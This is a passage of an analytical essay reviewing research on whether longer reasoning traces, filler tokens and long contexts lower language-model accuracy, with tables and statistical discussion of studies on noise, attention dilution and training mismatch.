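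The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across setups, or almost three problems. The variation disappeared with more precise arithmetic. In one example, the model wrote "know" on one setup, where that word had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. On another setup, "have" led by 0.01 points, so the model wrote "have", and the traces diverged from there.

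The rounding errors were in the hidden states, but their large effect came after they changed a written token. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether such errors can also change an answer when the whole trace stays the same. Their results show that accuracy varies between setups, not that it falls as reasoning gets longer.

Hidden noise could still matter without a long chain of operations, because the answer position attends to many earlier positions at once. Independent errors at those positions would partly cancel out, so adding positions wouldn't necessarily make the answer worse. The added positions would do more harm if they drew attention away from the question, but that would be context dilution rather than errors accumulating from step to step. Researchers can use filler to look for such effects.

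### Whether random noise can cause directed errors

Random noise can combine with a model's biases to push answers in a particular direction. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model wrote one decoded letter per line and then the whole word. It could decode the letters S, T, A and Z correctly but answer "STAY", because that is a much more probable word than "STAZ".

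GPT-4's preference for probable words could make its final answers more or less accurate. With a shift of four places, it made a mistake in the letters but still gave the right answer for 34 of 100 common words and only 1 of 100 nonsense strings. It decoded every letter correctly but then gave a wrong answer for 7 of the common words and 14 of the nonsense strings. The mistakes in the letters may be partly random, but the final answers tend towards familiar words.

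Some of the noise in this task comes from hidden computation. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 places, although the number of written lines stayed the same. The mistakes therefore seem to depend on how much work the model does to produce each letter, not on the length of the trace. In this they resemble the risk from difficulty in the toy model. The written letters still mattered, because GPT-4 did about as badly as without any reasoning when Prabhakar and colleagues told it to write an asterisk in place of each letter.

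Combining many answers can help separate scattered errors from errors that lean in one direction. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If many long traces for the same student produced scattered grade predictions, averaging them would remove most of the error. A shared drift towards sleep and stress would remain, whether it came from the written reasoning or from a preference in the model.

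A preference like the one that leads GPT-4 to "STAY" doesn't easily explain that drift. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours when it answered without reasoning, so noise that made it fall back on its first impression should have kept study hours important. Random noise could weaken their influence, but it wouldn't explain why sleep and stress gained influence. Explaining the drift through noise would require assuming a preference for sleep and stress that appears only once the model starts to reason.

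## Adding tokens that carry no content

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are the most direct test of whether extra computation can lower accuracy. They contain no reasoning steps that could go wrong and no distractors that could mislead the model, so any harm they do must have another cause. Early studies mostly found that dots helped little in models that had never trained with them. Many newer models do benefit, so researchers can test whether the benefit lasts as the filler gets longer.

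### Counting before the answer

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave models arithmetic expressions and told them to answer immediately. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, followed by the question and a line that counted from 1 up to some number. Where a model's interface allowed it, Greenblatt also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the reply, so the model could not write out steps first. The table shows the share of correct answers.

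| Model | No filler | To 30 | To 100 | To 300 | To 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 51.2% | 52.2% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 41.3% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The curve for Opus 4.5 is an inverted U, but its late fall is weak evidence. The percentages match a set of 600 problems, so the drop from 58.7% to 55.5% is a net loss of 19 correct answers. Greenblatt compares conditions with paired tests, which depend mainly on how many problems were answered correctly in one condition but not the other. A net loss of 19 is significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 95 problems changed in this way. The p-value for the rise between no filler and counting to 100 implies that about 119 changed there, with roughly 95 going from wrong to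 right and 24 from right to wrong. If as many changed during the late fall, the p-value for that fall would be about 0.08. Comparing the highest point on a curve with the last one also tends to exaggerate a fall, and Opus 4 shows no fall.

The result for GPT-4.1 is firmer. The model never gained much from filler, and counting to 1,000 reduced its correct answers from 95 with no filler to 66. The p-value would be about 0.02 even in the weakest case, where the model solved completely different problems in the two conditions. The two sets of solved problems almost certainly overlap a lot, which would make the p-value much smaller.

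On a second set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% without filler to 51.5% with counting to 1,000, then fell slightly to 50.2% with counting to 3,000. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that counting to 100 takes about 200 tokens, so counting to 3,000 takes at least 6,000. Many real reasoning traces are no longer than that.

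Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of counting. Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 46.2% with one copy to 60.4% with ten, and was 59.9% with forty. Repeats are not strictly filler, because each copy contains the question. A second copy also lets the model process the start of the expression after seeing the end, which it can't do with only one. But forty copies probably come to more than a thousand tokens, so a prompt can get much longer with little or no loss of accuracy.

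The two methods had opposite effects on Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic. Counting to 100, which adds about 200 tokens with no information about the problem, cut its accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, a drop far too large to be chance, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. On the competition problems, however, counting to 300 raised the model's accuracy from 46.1% to 53.3%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained from counting on both sets. A row of numbers may interfere with Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic in particular, or it may have disrupted the way the model gives its answers.

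In Greenblatt's tests of Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, the presence of filler tokens mattered much more than the type of filler or the prompt's explanation that it would give models "extra space to process the problem". When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as normal. When it contained filler but didn't explain it, accuracy was 50.4%. Replacing the numbers used as filler with ellipses gave 50%, and replacing them with lorem ipsum, a dummy Latin text, gave 51%.

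### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues found gains on four kinds of task. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures show accuracy without filler and then with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
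| Name a letter in a recalled word | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a small system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 got slightly easier equations, so its last figure isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek V3's. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved a little on letters but not on addition.

The gains shrank when the filler was very long, but every length the researchers tried on the equations still beat no filler. The five solved examples in each prompt also contained filler, so a question followed by 500 dots came with about 2,500 more in the examples. The smaller gains may therefore be partly due to the length of the whole prompt.

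Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models were using the dots. As a transformer runs, the software stores numbers for each position, which later positions read through attention. The researchers took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to recall, and copied these stored numbers from one question to the other at the filler positions alone. For instance, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the other for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). If the models aren't using the dots, copying the numbers stored for the dots in the silicon question into the Mozart question should leave the answer at 128.

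With 100 dots, the answer to the copied question rose on average from about 96th to 11th place among possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. On the equations, the answer rose from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave it only 6% of the time. More often, the transplant changed the model's answer to something else.

The location of the information also mattered. When the model had to add two facts, the researchers could read the first fact at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Copying only those 12 had 93% of the effect of copying all 53, while copying the other 41 had little effect.

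This fits the earlier finding that the answer position gets information about the question through the filler. With 100 dots, about 18% of the answer position's attention went to the filler, and in the middle layers 5–12% of the filler positions' attention went to the question.

The transplants also matter for directed errors, because the numbers stored behind the dots could pull the model towards a particular wrong answer even though the dots looked the same in both questions. In principle, a model's hidden states can therefore carry a distractor forward without any text about it. This makes it more plausible that a trace sometimes only reflects a drift that is already under way. But the experimenters inserted the wrong value themselves, and nobody has shown that a distractor gains influence in this way as filler gets longer.

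### Spaces, padding and lists of animals

Some kinds of filler reduce accuracy much more. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted up to 8,192 copies of one token between a multiple-choice question and the word "Answer:". They tried spaces, line breaks, tabs, periods, dashes and padding tokens. The table shows how spaces affected accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, where guessing among four options gives about 25%.

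| Spaces | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| 512 | 67.5% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 64.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| 2,048 | 32.5% | 78.2% | 45.9% |
| 4,096 | 27.5% | 48.7% | 27.3% |
| 8,192 | 25.7% | 25.1% | 17.2% |

All three models eventually did no better than guessing. Badly formatted answers can't explain this, because the researchers compared only the probabilities that the model gave to the option letters. The inputs also hadn't exceeded Llama's limit of about 131,000 tokens. Jang and colleagues suggest that such long runs of one token were rare in the training data, so the models never learned to handle them.

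Results with padding tokens support this explanation. A padding token is a placeholder that software adds to make texts equally long, and models normally learn nothing from it. Adding more than 64 of them severely reduced accuracy in every model except Llama. Llama has no dedicated padding token, so it used the token that marks the end of a text instead. It still did better with 256 of those than with no filler.

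Smaller models often gained the most from filler. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved by as much as 12.4 points. Extra tokens can therefore give a model useful room for computation, but too many of them, or the wrong kind, can ruin its answers. This seems to happen because the input differs from what the model was trained on. A run of 8,000 spaces is a very strange input, whereas a reasoning model has had plenty of practice with 8,000 tokens of its own reasoning, so these collapses are weak evidence of how far ordinary reasoning would reduce accuracy.

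Baherwani and colleagues found the largest fall when they compared 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication problems. Each filler was a sequence of about 100 tokens, the same for every question. With ten solved examples and no filler, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right. Fibonacci numbers raised this to 92.1%, while counting lowered it to 89.2%. Prime numbers lowered it to 80.6%, repeating the word "pause" to 11.7%, and lists of animals or fruits to zero.

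The model could still multiply, but after a list of animals it abandoned the short answer format of the examples and produced long outputs. Replacing a quarter of the Fibonacci numbers with animal names made it write so much that the server timed out. The result also depended on how the researchers ran the model. Through a commercial service, the same model scored 99.3% without filler and 99.2% with counting. The fall to zero therefore shows that an accuracy test can make a model appear to have lost an ability when it has only stopped giving answers in the expected form. The same could happen when a long reasoning trace ends without a clear answer.

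### Effects other than extra computation

The argument from decline depends on what extra computation does, but filler tokens don't isolate that effect, because each one also takes some attention and changes the states of the tokens after it. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, found that these changes can affect accuracy even when the filler can't help compute the answer.

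Researchers put a row of slashes between the model's general instructions and the question. Because the slashes came before the question, they could not carry any information about it. Even so, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH-500 rose from 72.4% to 75.0%.

Shi and colleagues explain the gain by what happens when the question's tokens attend to the slashes. All the slashes have nearly the same state, so attending to them shrinks the usual result of attention by some factor λ and adds roughly the same shift every time:

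new attention output = λ × old attention output + shift

In the first layer, this moves many of the network's internal values away from zero, which the researchers think makes digits and operators stand out more. To test this explanation, they left out the slashes and moved the values directly. The mathematics model reached 73.4%. On the same test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 43.0% to 44.9% with slashes and to 45.8% with the direct change. The gains are modest, and the researchers tuned both methods, but a model can evidently get a similar benefit without extra tokens.

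The same mechanism might also explain a decline in accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of slashes from 0 to 70, short runs tended to help, but accuracy dropped sharply once there were too many. They argue that the shift grows with every slash until it distorts the meaning of the question's tokens. If so, accuracy can rise and then fall even though the added tokens contribute no content and no processing of the problem.

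Other studies found little or no benefit from filler before the question, so this effect is probably a small part of the gains that Greenblatt and Brauer and colleagues observed. But it also occurs with filler after the question. In one test by Baherwani and colleagues, Qwen3-235B multiplied correctly 57.3% of the time without filler and 60.9% with counting after the question. When the researchers prevented the counting tokens from attending to anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%.

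Someone might therefore defend premise 1 by saying that added computation never lowers accuracy by itself, and that filler does so only through side effects such as lost attention or distorted states. That may be true, but reasoning tokens also take attention and change later states, so a decline under longer reasoning could come from the same side effects. With this defence, premise 1 survives, but the argument no longer shows that the tokens' content affects the answer. If we instead count the side effects as part of adding computation, the results with GPT-4.1 and with long runs of spaces contradict the premise.

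### Token identity and meaning

A token's identity, which is its place in the model's vocabulary, can matter even when its meaning does not. So if animal names and Fibonacci numbers have different effects, that doesn't by itself show that content matters.

Each token enters the first layer as its own list of numbers, and the network's weights turn different lists into different patterns of attention. The model can therefore work better with some tokens than with others. Similarly, someone doing sums by hand may make fewer mistakes on squared paper than on glossy paper, though neither contains any hint about the sums.

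What filler lacks is information about the problem. If Q is the question and T is the sequence of tokens that follows it, then for filler

P(T | Q) = P(T)

because every question gets the same sequence. Someone who saw only the filler would learn nothing about which question came before it. That holds for "cat dog bear" as much as for a row of dots. A written step such as "102" in the calculation of 17 × 6 + 5 is different, because another question would have led to another number. The content account is about this kind of information, so it gets no support from the finding that some fillers work better than others.

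The differences between fillers also don't follow their meaning in any obvious way. Brauer and colleagues got weaker results with scrambled sequences, and Shi and colleagues compared slashes with question marks, using the best length they found for each. In the model that gained 2.6 points from slashes, question marks lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, slashes raised accuracy by 3.2 points and question marks lowered it by 5.4.

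The best filler also depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt. When both models had ten solved multiplication examples, counting improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy more than any other filler but had no effect on Qwen3-235B's. The fillers that helped Qwen3-235B most with examples hurt it most without them. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered its accuracy without examples, and all 17 raised it with ten. If the fillers worked through their content, we would expect their effects to be more consistent across models and prompts.

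Such differences make it harder to test the content account by rewriting a trace. If accuracy drops when researchers replace a trace with other text of the same length, the reason may be only that the new tokens are less useful for computation. It is stronger evidence for the content account if the model's answer changes to the specific value that the new text supports.

### Whether filler is a fair comparison

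In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the filler, whereas a reasoning model generates its own tokens. A transformer computes the same states for a given sequence, apart from rounding, whether it generated the tokens or received them. But a model that generates its own tokens can record a result in its choice of tokens.

Two tests suggest that the benefit of filler doesn't depend on whether the model or the researchers write it. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a version of Kimi trained to reason, to write the filler. It followed the format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 numbers. Baherwani and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write the word "pause" repeatedly before multiplying. It scored 82.0%, compared with 80.7% when they supplied the same filler and 71.8% without any.

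A model asked to generate its own filler may start reasoning in words. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to count before solving arithmetic expressions, it wrote out real reasoning about 60% of the time. They discarded those answers, and 67% of the rest were correct. When they prevented written reasoning altogether, accuracy was only 57–58%. The model had probably reasoned in words on the harder problems, so discarding those answers left the easier ones. This selection effect makes filler look more useful than it is.

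These tests measured gains from short filler, so they don't show whether thousands of self-generated dots would eventually lower accuracy, as thousands of supplied spaces do.

### How large a decline filler can explain

When ordinary filler lowers accuracy, the drop is usually small. On Greenblatt's two sets of problems, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never scored more than about three and a half points below their best, and both scored higher with the longest filler than with none. The large drops mainly involved unusual inputs, answers in the wrong format, and one unexplained result with Gemini 3 Pro.

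A defender of the argument from decline could therefore replace the claim that extra computation never hurts with a comparison. For the same model, questions and lengths, let

D = (fall in accuracy with longer reasoning) − (fall in accuracy with longer filler)

If D is clearly above zero, the added length alone probably doesn't explain the whole decline. In the counting task with distractors, for example, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost perfect to between 85% and 90%. If filler of the same length lowered its accuracy by one point, D would be between 9 and 14 points. If filler lowered it by twelve points, the added length might explain the whole decline.

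The choice of filler could bias D. Strange filler could lower accuracy more than ordinary text would, making D too small. A row of dots may be easier for a model to ignore than sentences, making D too large. It would help to use several kinds of filler and to check that each lowers accuracy very little at short lengths.

None of these filler studies used the tasks on which Gema, Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy. Researchers could easily test this on the counting task by inserting several thousand dots after the question about an apple and an orange, before the model answers, and checking whether it still answers 2. They should avoid using a counting sequence as filler, since a long row of numbers might act as another distractor when the model has to count fruits.

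## Longer contexts and reasoning lengths unfamiliar from training

Even if filler rarely does much harm, a long reasoning trace could still lower accuracy by leaving less attention for the question (context dilution) or by having a length or format unfamiliar from training (training mismatch). Of the explanations for a decline, these two best fit the view that reasoning tokens only add computation. Most of the evidence about them comes from long inputs, such as questions surrounded by irrelevant text.

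### How attention spreads over more tokens

A transformer turns attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each token's weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose one relevant token scores s points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens. Its weight is then

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

If the relevant token's advantage s is 5, it gets 60% of the weight among 100 tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000. The model would have to raise s to about 9.6 to keep the token's weight at 60%.

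The loss depends heavily on how the added tokens score. If the 9,900 extra tokens score five points lower than the ordinary ones, the relevant token keeps 47% of the weight. But if we add just ten tokens to the original 100 and they score as high as the relevant one, its weight drops to 9%. A few high-scoring tokens can therefore take more attention than thousands that the model has learned to score low.

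Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave a model two prompts with a small difference, such as a single word, followed both with the same human-written text, and compared the hidden states. After t tokens, the difference between the hidden states was roughly proportional to t^−α, with α between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. Text ten times as long therefore left a difference 20–28% as large. In models at an early stage of training, raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens stopped the fading, which suggests that diluted attention caused it in those models.

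However, a weaker influence does not necessarily make the answer worse. In one case from the filler experiments, the question's direct share of attention fell sharply while accuracy rose.

### Long inputs that a model can still recite

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tried to separate the effect of context length from the difficulty of finding information. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put irrelevant text between the two. In the simplest task, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three of them. The main tests used two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

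The first irrelevant text consisted of essays by the programmer Paul Graham. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2 points.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with whitespace. Llama still lost 48 points on the variable sums, and Mistral lost 30 on GSM8K. In one example, the evidence was x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that x3 couldn't be found because x2 was unknown.

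Next, they moved the evidence to the end, beside the question, and put the whitespace before both. The evidence was now as close to the question as in a short prompt, but accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

Finally, they masked the irrelevant tokens so that no later token could attend to them, but left the position numbers unchanged. The table shows accuracy with no masked tokens and with 30,000 of them.

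| Task | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

A masked token gets no attention, so dilution can't explain these losses. On HumanEval, Llama lost more with masked tokens (50 points) than with visible spaces (19.4 points). Du and colleagues think the losses come from a bias towards certain positions, which models acquire in training. A transformer uses position numbers when it computes attention, and here it had to connect, for example, evidence near position 300 with a question near position 30,300.

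The GSM8K result is especially relevant to reasoning because the evidence in that task included written solution steps. The model mostly had to finish a solution, but it still lost accuracy when the steps were far away.

Larger commercial models of the time held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had no trouble with the variable sums when the filler was whitespace, and Gemini's accuracy on GSM8K even rose.

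### Position gaps and rival statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking test on MMLU with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. With masked tokens, accuracy again fell by 11 to 18 points, so the effect isn't limited to the original two models. But Liu also compared masked text with the same text left visible, and the result changes how we should interpret the drop.

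In this comparison, the model reads a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of other text, then has to give the code. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right 96–99% of the time when neutral filler was visible and 48–54% when Liu masked it. The model did far better with visible filler, even though the length was the same and visible filler could only take attention away from the code.

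Masking therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length, because it also leaves a gap in the position numbers that never occurs in ordinary text. This makes it a clear case of training mismatch. A reasoning trace has no such gap, since the model fills every position as it writes. Llama's 50-point loss shows how much an unfamiliar arrangement can hurt performance on a simple sum, but we can't infer from it what effect 30,000 tokens of the model's own reasoning would have.

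Visible filler can lower accuracy. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of whitespace lowered it to 36.0%. As with the long runs of spaces in the filler experiments, the larger drop looks more like an effect of strange input than of length.

Liu found much larger losses when the surrounding text contained rival statements. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across five models was 97–100% when no other sentence gave a code for the river and 25–52% when at least one did. Sentences with the same wording that gave codes for other things did little harm. The share of attention on the correct sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' losses, whereas the logarithm of length explained only 2–8%. These are correlations, since Liu didn't change the attention directly. The models are also small.

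So dilution does occur, but in this task it comes mostly from rivals, which makes it less useful to a defender of the computation account. A statement about the river is a rival because of its content. If a reasoning trace about two games contains both "there are 2 games" and "13 × 2 = 26", the second statement may draw attention away from the first. An equally long sentence about the weather probably wouldn't. To explain a decline without referring to content, the defender needs neutral tokens to cause the dilution, but neutral tokens barely reduce accuracy in most of these models.

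Retrieving a code is much easier than reasoning, though. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports that on logic problems with a proof depth of zero, accuracy fell from 99% to 86% as the typical input grew from 133 to 2,604 tokens. The extra text may have included competing information as well as neutral material.

### Irrelevant blocks in a counting task

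*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) also describes a case in which length and attention do not change together. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and repeat a random token. Its replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the context.

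Without inserted text, the running count was never wrong in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. By step 100 the prompt was about 5,900 tokens long, and the count stayed correct for another 300 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each new record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The block had much less effect, if any, on copying the code and adding the numbers.

Each block was removed from the history after its own step, so the blocks made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. If the new tokens receive no more attention on average than the existing ones, this lowers the attention weight on any earlier token by at most about 12%. That seems far too little to disrupt a count that had stayed accurate through a much larger increase in length. The block may have disrupted the count by changing the layout, since every earlier record had directly followed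 the model's previous reply.

Further tests showed that the count depends strongly on the text. Serval replaced the count in one of the model's own replies with a number 10 too high, and the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In another test of 200 steps, the irrelevant blocks caused miscounts in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the phrase "last valid counter" and the correct number before each record prevented every miscount, while adding neutral text of the same length still left errors in 19 of 20 runs.

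The reminder and the neutral text added the same number of tokens, so neither dilution nor length explains their different effects. Serval notes that they also differed in wording and tone, so the number in the reminder may not explain all of the difference. A separate test of whether the blocks' content or their form caused the errors was inconclusive, because blocks that listed codes from the task and blocks of the same form with irrelevant codes each led to a wrong count in 19 of 20 runs.

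### Attention limits or accumulating errors

In their puzzle experiments, Guo and colleagues also tested their attention-based explanation against the alternative that errors accumulate at a constant rate, as in the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model. They argue that the risk of an error rises with each step because the model must recover the current arrangement of items from earlier text, which gets harder as the chain grows.

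GPT-4o's accuracy falls faster than it would if the risk of error per move were constant. Its accuracy of 78% on puzzles with 10 moves would then imply about 47% with 30 moves and 29% with 50. The actual figures were 34% with 30 moves and less than 10% beyond 50. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also rejected a constant risk. But longer puzzles may require more searching for each move, so a rising risk need not come from attention.

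To separate the explanations further, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the best possible length. They predicted a gain of at least 5 points if models fail because they prefer the wrong length, and less than 3 points if the cause is a limit on attention, the explanation they favor. Accuracy on puzzles with more than 20 moves rose by 0.9 points. They also urged twelve models to reason for longer, predicting a gain of more than 10 points if length preference is the cause and less than 2 if attention is. The gains were between 0.6 and 1.2 points.

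These results fit the attention explanation, but the thresholds make the test look more decisive than it is. Guo and colleagues set the thresholds for the rival explanation themselves, and Wu and colleagues never predicted such gains. A third intervention, telling a model how many moves the best solution needed, met one of the thresholds, raising accuracy by 5.7 points on average.

The experiment is more informative about training mismatch. If long chains failed mainly because the model had too little training on them, 5,000 good examples should probably have helped more. But the experiment used only one small model and a modest training set, so too little training could still explain the failure.

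Two other studies help separate length from the number of dependent steps. In the original version of the logic problems, deeper proofs came with longer inputs, and length accounted for nearly all the errors in a statistical model. When the researchers gave problems of every depth the same context, length and depth had comparable effects. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested agents on programming tasks with chains of dependent repairs. Scores fell as the chains got longer, even among runs with similar context lengths. Length can lower accuracy, but it is often blamed for errors caused by the added difficulty of longer problems.

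### Models accustomed to different lengths

If training mismatch explains the declines, models that routinely write long traces should tolerate length better. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* allows such a comparison because it sorted each model's 450 answers on MATH-500 by length and divided them into tenths. The table gives accuracy and average length in words.

| Model | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
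|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.4% (403) | 62.2% (2,580) | 44.4% (4,525) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.7% (1,006) | 51.1% (3,147) | 24.4% (4,727) |
| QwQ-32B | 80.0% (1,173) | 66.7% (3,613) | 73.3% (7,074) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 75.6% (2,043) | 68.9% (4,961) | 84.4% (8,898) |

Training mismatch predicts this pattern. Qwen3 typically wrote about five times as much as R1, and it was still accurate at lengths where R1 failed more than half the time. Qwen3 and QwQ also wrote the most superfluous text. On average, they could have skipped the last 91% of the steps in their correct traces and still given the right answer, compared with 69% for R1. A model that often continues long after it could have answered has had plenty of practice at keeping a correct answer.

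But the comparison has serious weaknesses. Each tenth contains only 45 answers, so Qwen3's rise from 68.9% to 84.4% amounts to seven more correct answers. The models also set their own reasoning lengths, so a selection effect is possible. The researchers favour that explanation for R1, but think Qwen3 just tends to produce long traces.

The token limit may matter even more. The stated limit was 8,192 tokens, and the longest traces of R1 and its distilled version both average about 4,600 words, so many of them may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Qwen3's longest traces averaged 8,898 words, so they can't have been subject to the same limit. The 40-point gap between Qwen3 and R1 could therefore come largely from unfinished answers.

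Looping is a more specific sign of unfamiliar lengths. In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 480 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition problems. Of the 31 that filled the model's 32,000-token window, 26 had got stuck in repetition. Training mismatch predicts such repetition, but a model may also start looping because it can't solve a problem, and the looping then fills the window.

### Why worked examples help

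In the grade-prediction task, longer reasoning shifted Claude Opus 4's predictions away from study hours and towards sleep and stress. Neither dilution nor training mismatch explains that shift easily. All the facts about the student are in the same short prompt, and under softmax the ratio between the weights of two tokens is

weight of study hours / weight of sleep = e^(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are their scores. The number of other tokens doesn't appear in this ratio. If longer reasoning merely adds tokens, study hours and sleep lose attention in the same proportion. We would then expect predictions that depend less on everything about the student, instead of predictions that depend more on sleep.

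In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, adding worked examples of 16 other students with their grades kept Opus 4's predictions tied to study hours. This adds to the difficulty for simple dilution. The examples lengthen the prompt and add more numbers for study, sleep and stress, so dilution would lead us to expect a larger drift.

A defender of dilution can reply that the examples belong to other students and so, like the codes for things other than the river, aren't true rivals. The examples also show the model which facts go with high grades, which could raise the score of study hours. This is a reasonable explanation of why the examples help, but it relies on their content and doesn't explain the original drift.

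The examples are also evidence against training mismatch, since they don't make a long reasoning trace any more familiar. But training mismatch is still possible, because the examples also make the task easier.

A more promising version of the training-mismatch explanation is that models are not used to writing long traces for easy questions. They usually write long traces for hard problems, where the obvious answer is often wrong. When instructed to reason at length about an easy question, they may look for a complication out of habit. This could explain why the errors move towards sleep and stress or towards the numbers in a distractor. But the habit would cause these errors through the complications the model writes down and then uses, so this version no longer supports the view that the content of the reasoning has no effect.

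### From long inputs to a model's own reasoning

Du and colleagues suggest that the effect of length may help explain why very long reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. However, long inputs also change how much a model reasons, which we need to consider before applying results on long inputs to reasoning traces.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages from Shakespeare's plays before difficult problems. On a set of olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens without the passages and 16,415 with them, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b wrote about a third as much with the passages, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, but Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy did not fall.

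The researchers tested whether the input itself caused models to stop early by removing the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and letting the model continue. The model finished within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it, even though the reasoning so far was identical. With the irrelevant text, the model also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less often. Prompting and targeted training did little to correct this.

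So a long input may lower accuracy partly because the model checks its work less. A model's own earlier reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), keeping the reasoning from previous turns in the context reduced Qwen3-8B's new reasoning from about 8,300 characters per turn to 3,600. But less checking can't explain cases where accuracy falls as the model reasons more.

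Unlike irrelevant text, a reasoning trace also keeps returning to the question. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of the reasoning on long math problems consisted of three-token sequences copied from the prompt. As the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, that share rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for a Claude model and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Copying brings the relevant facts closer to the answer, which should reduce dilution. But the model can also mistake a miscopied fact, or an earlier value it has since corrected, for the right one.

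The fading that Xiang measured may therefore exaggerate what happens in reasoning, because the text after the prompt in that experiment was unrelated to the prompt. The effect of training mismatch probably carries over to reasoning even less at moderate lengths, since reasoning models have been trained on thousands of tokens of their own writing but not on 30,000 masked positions.

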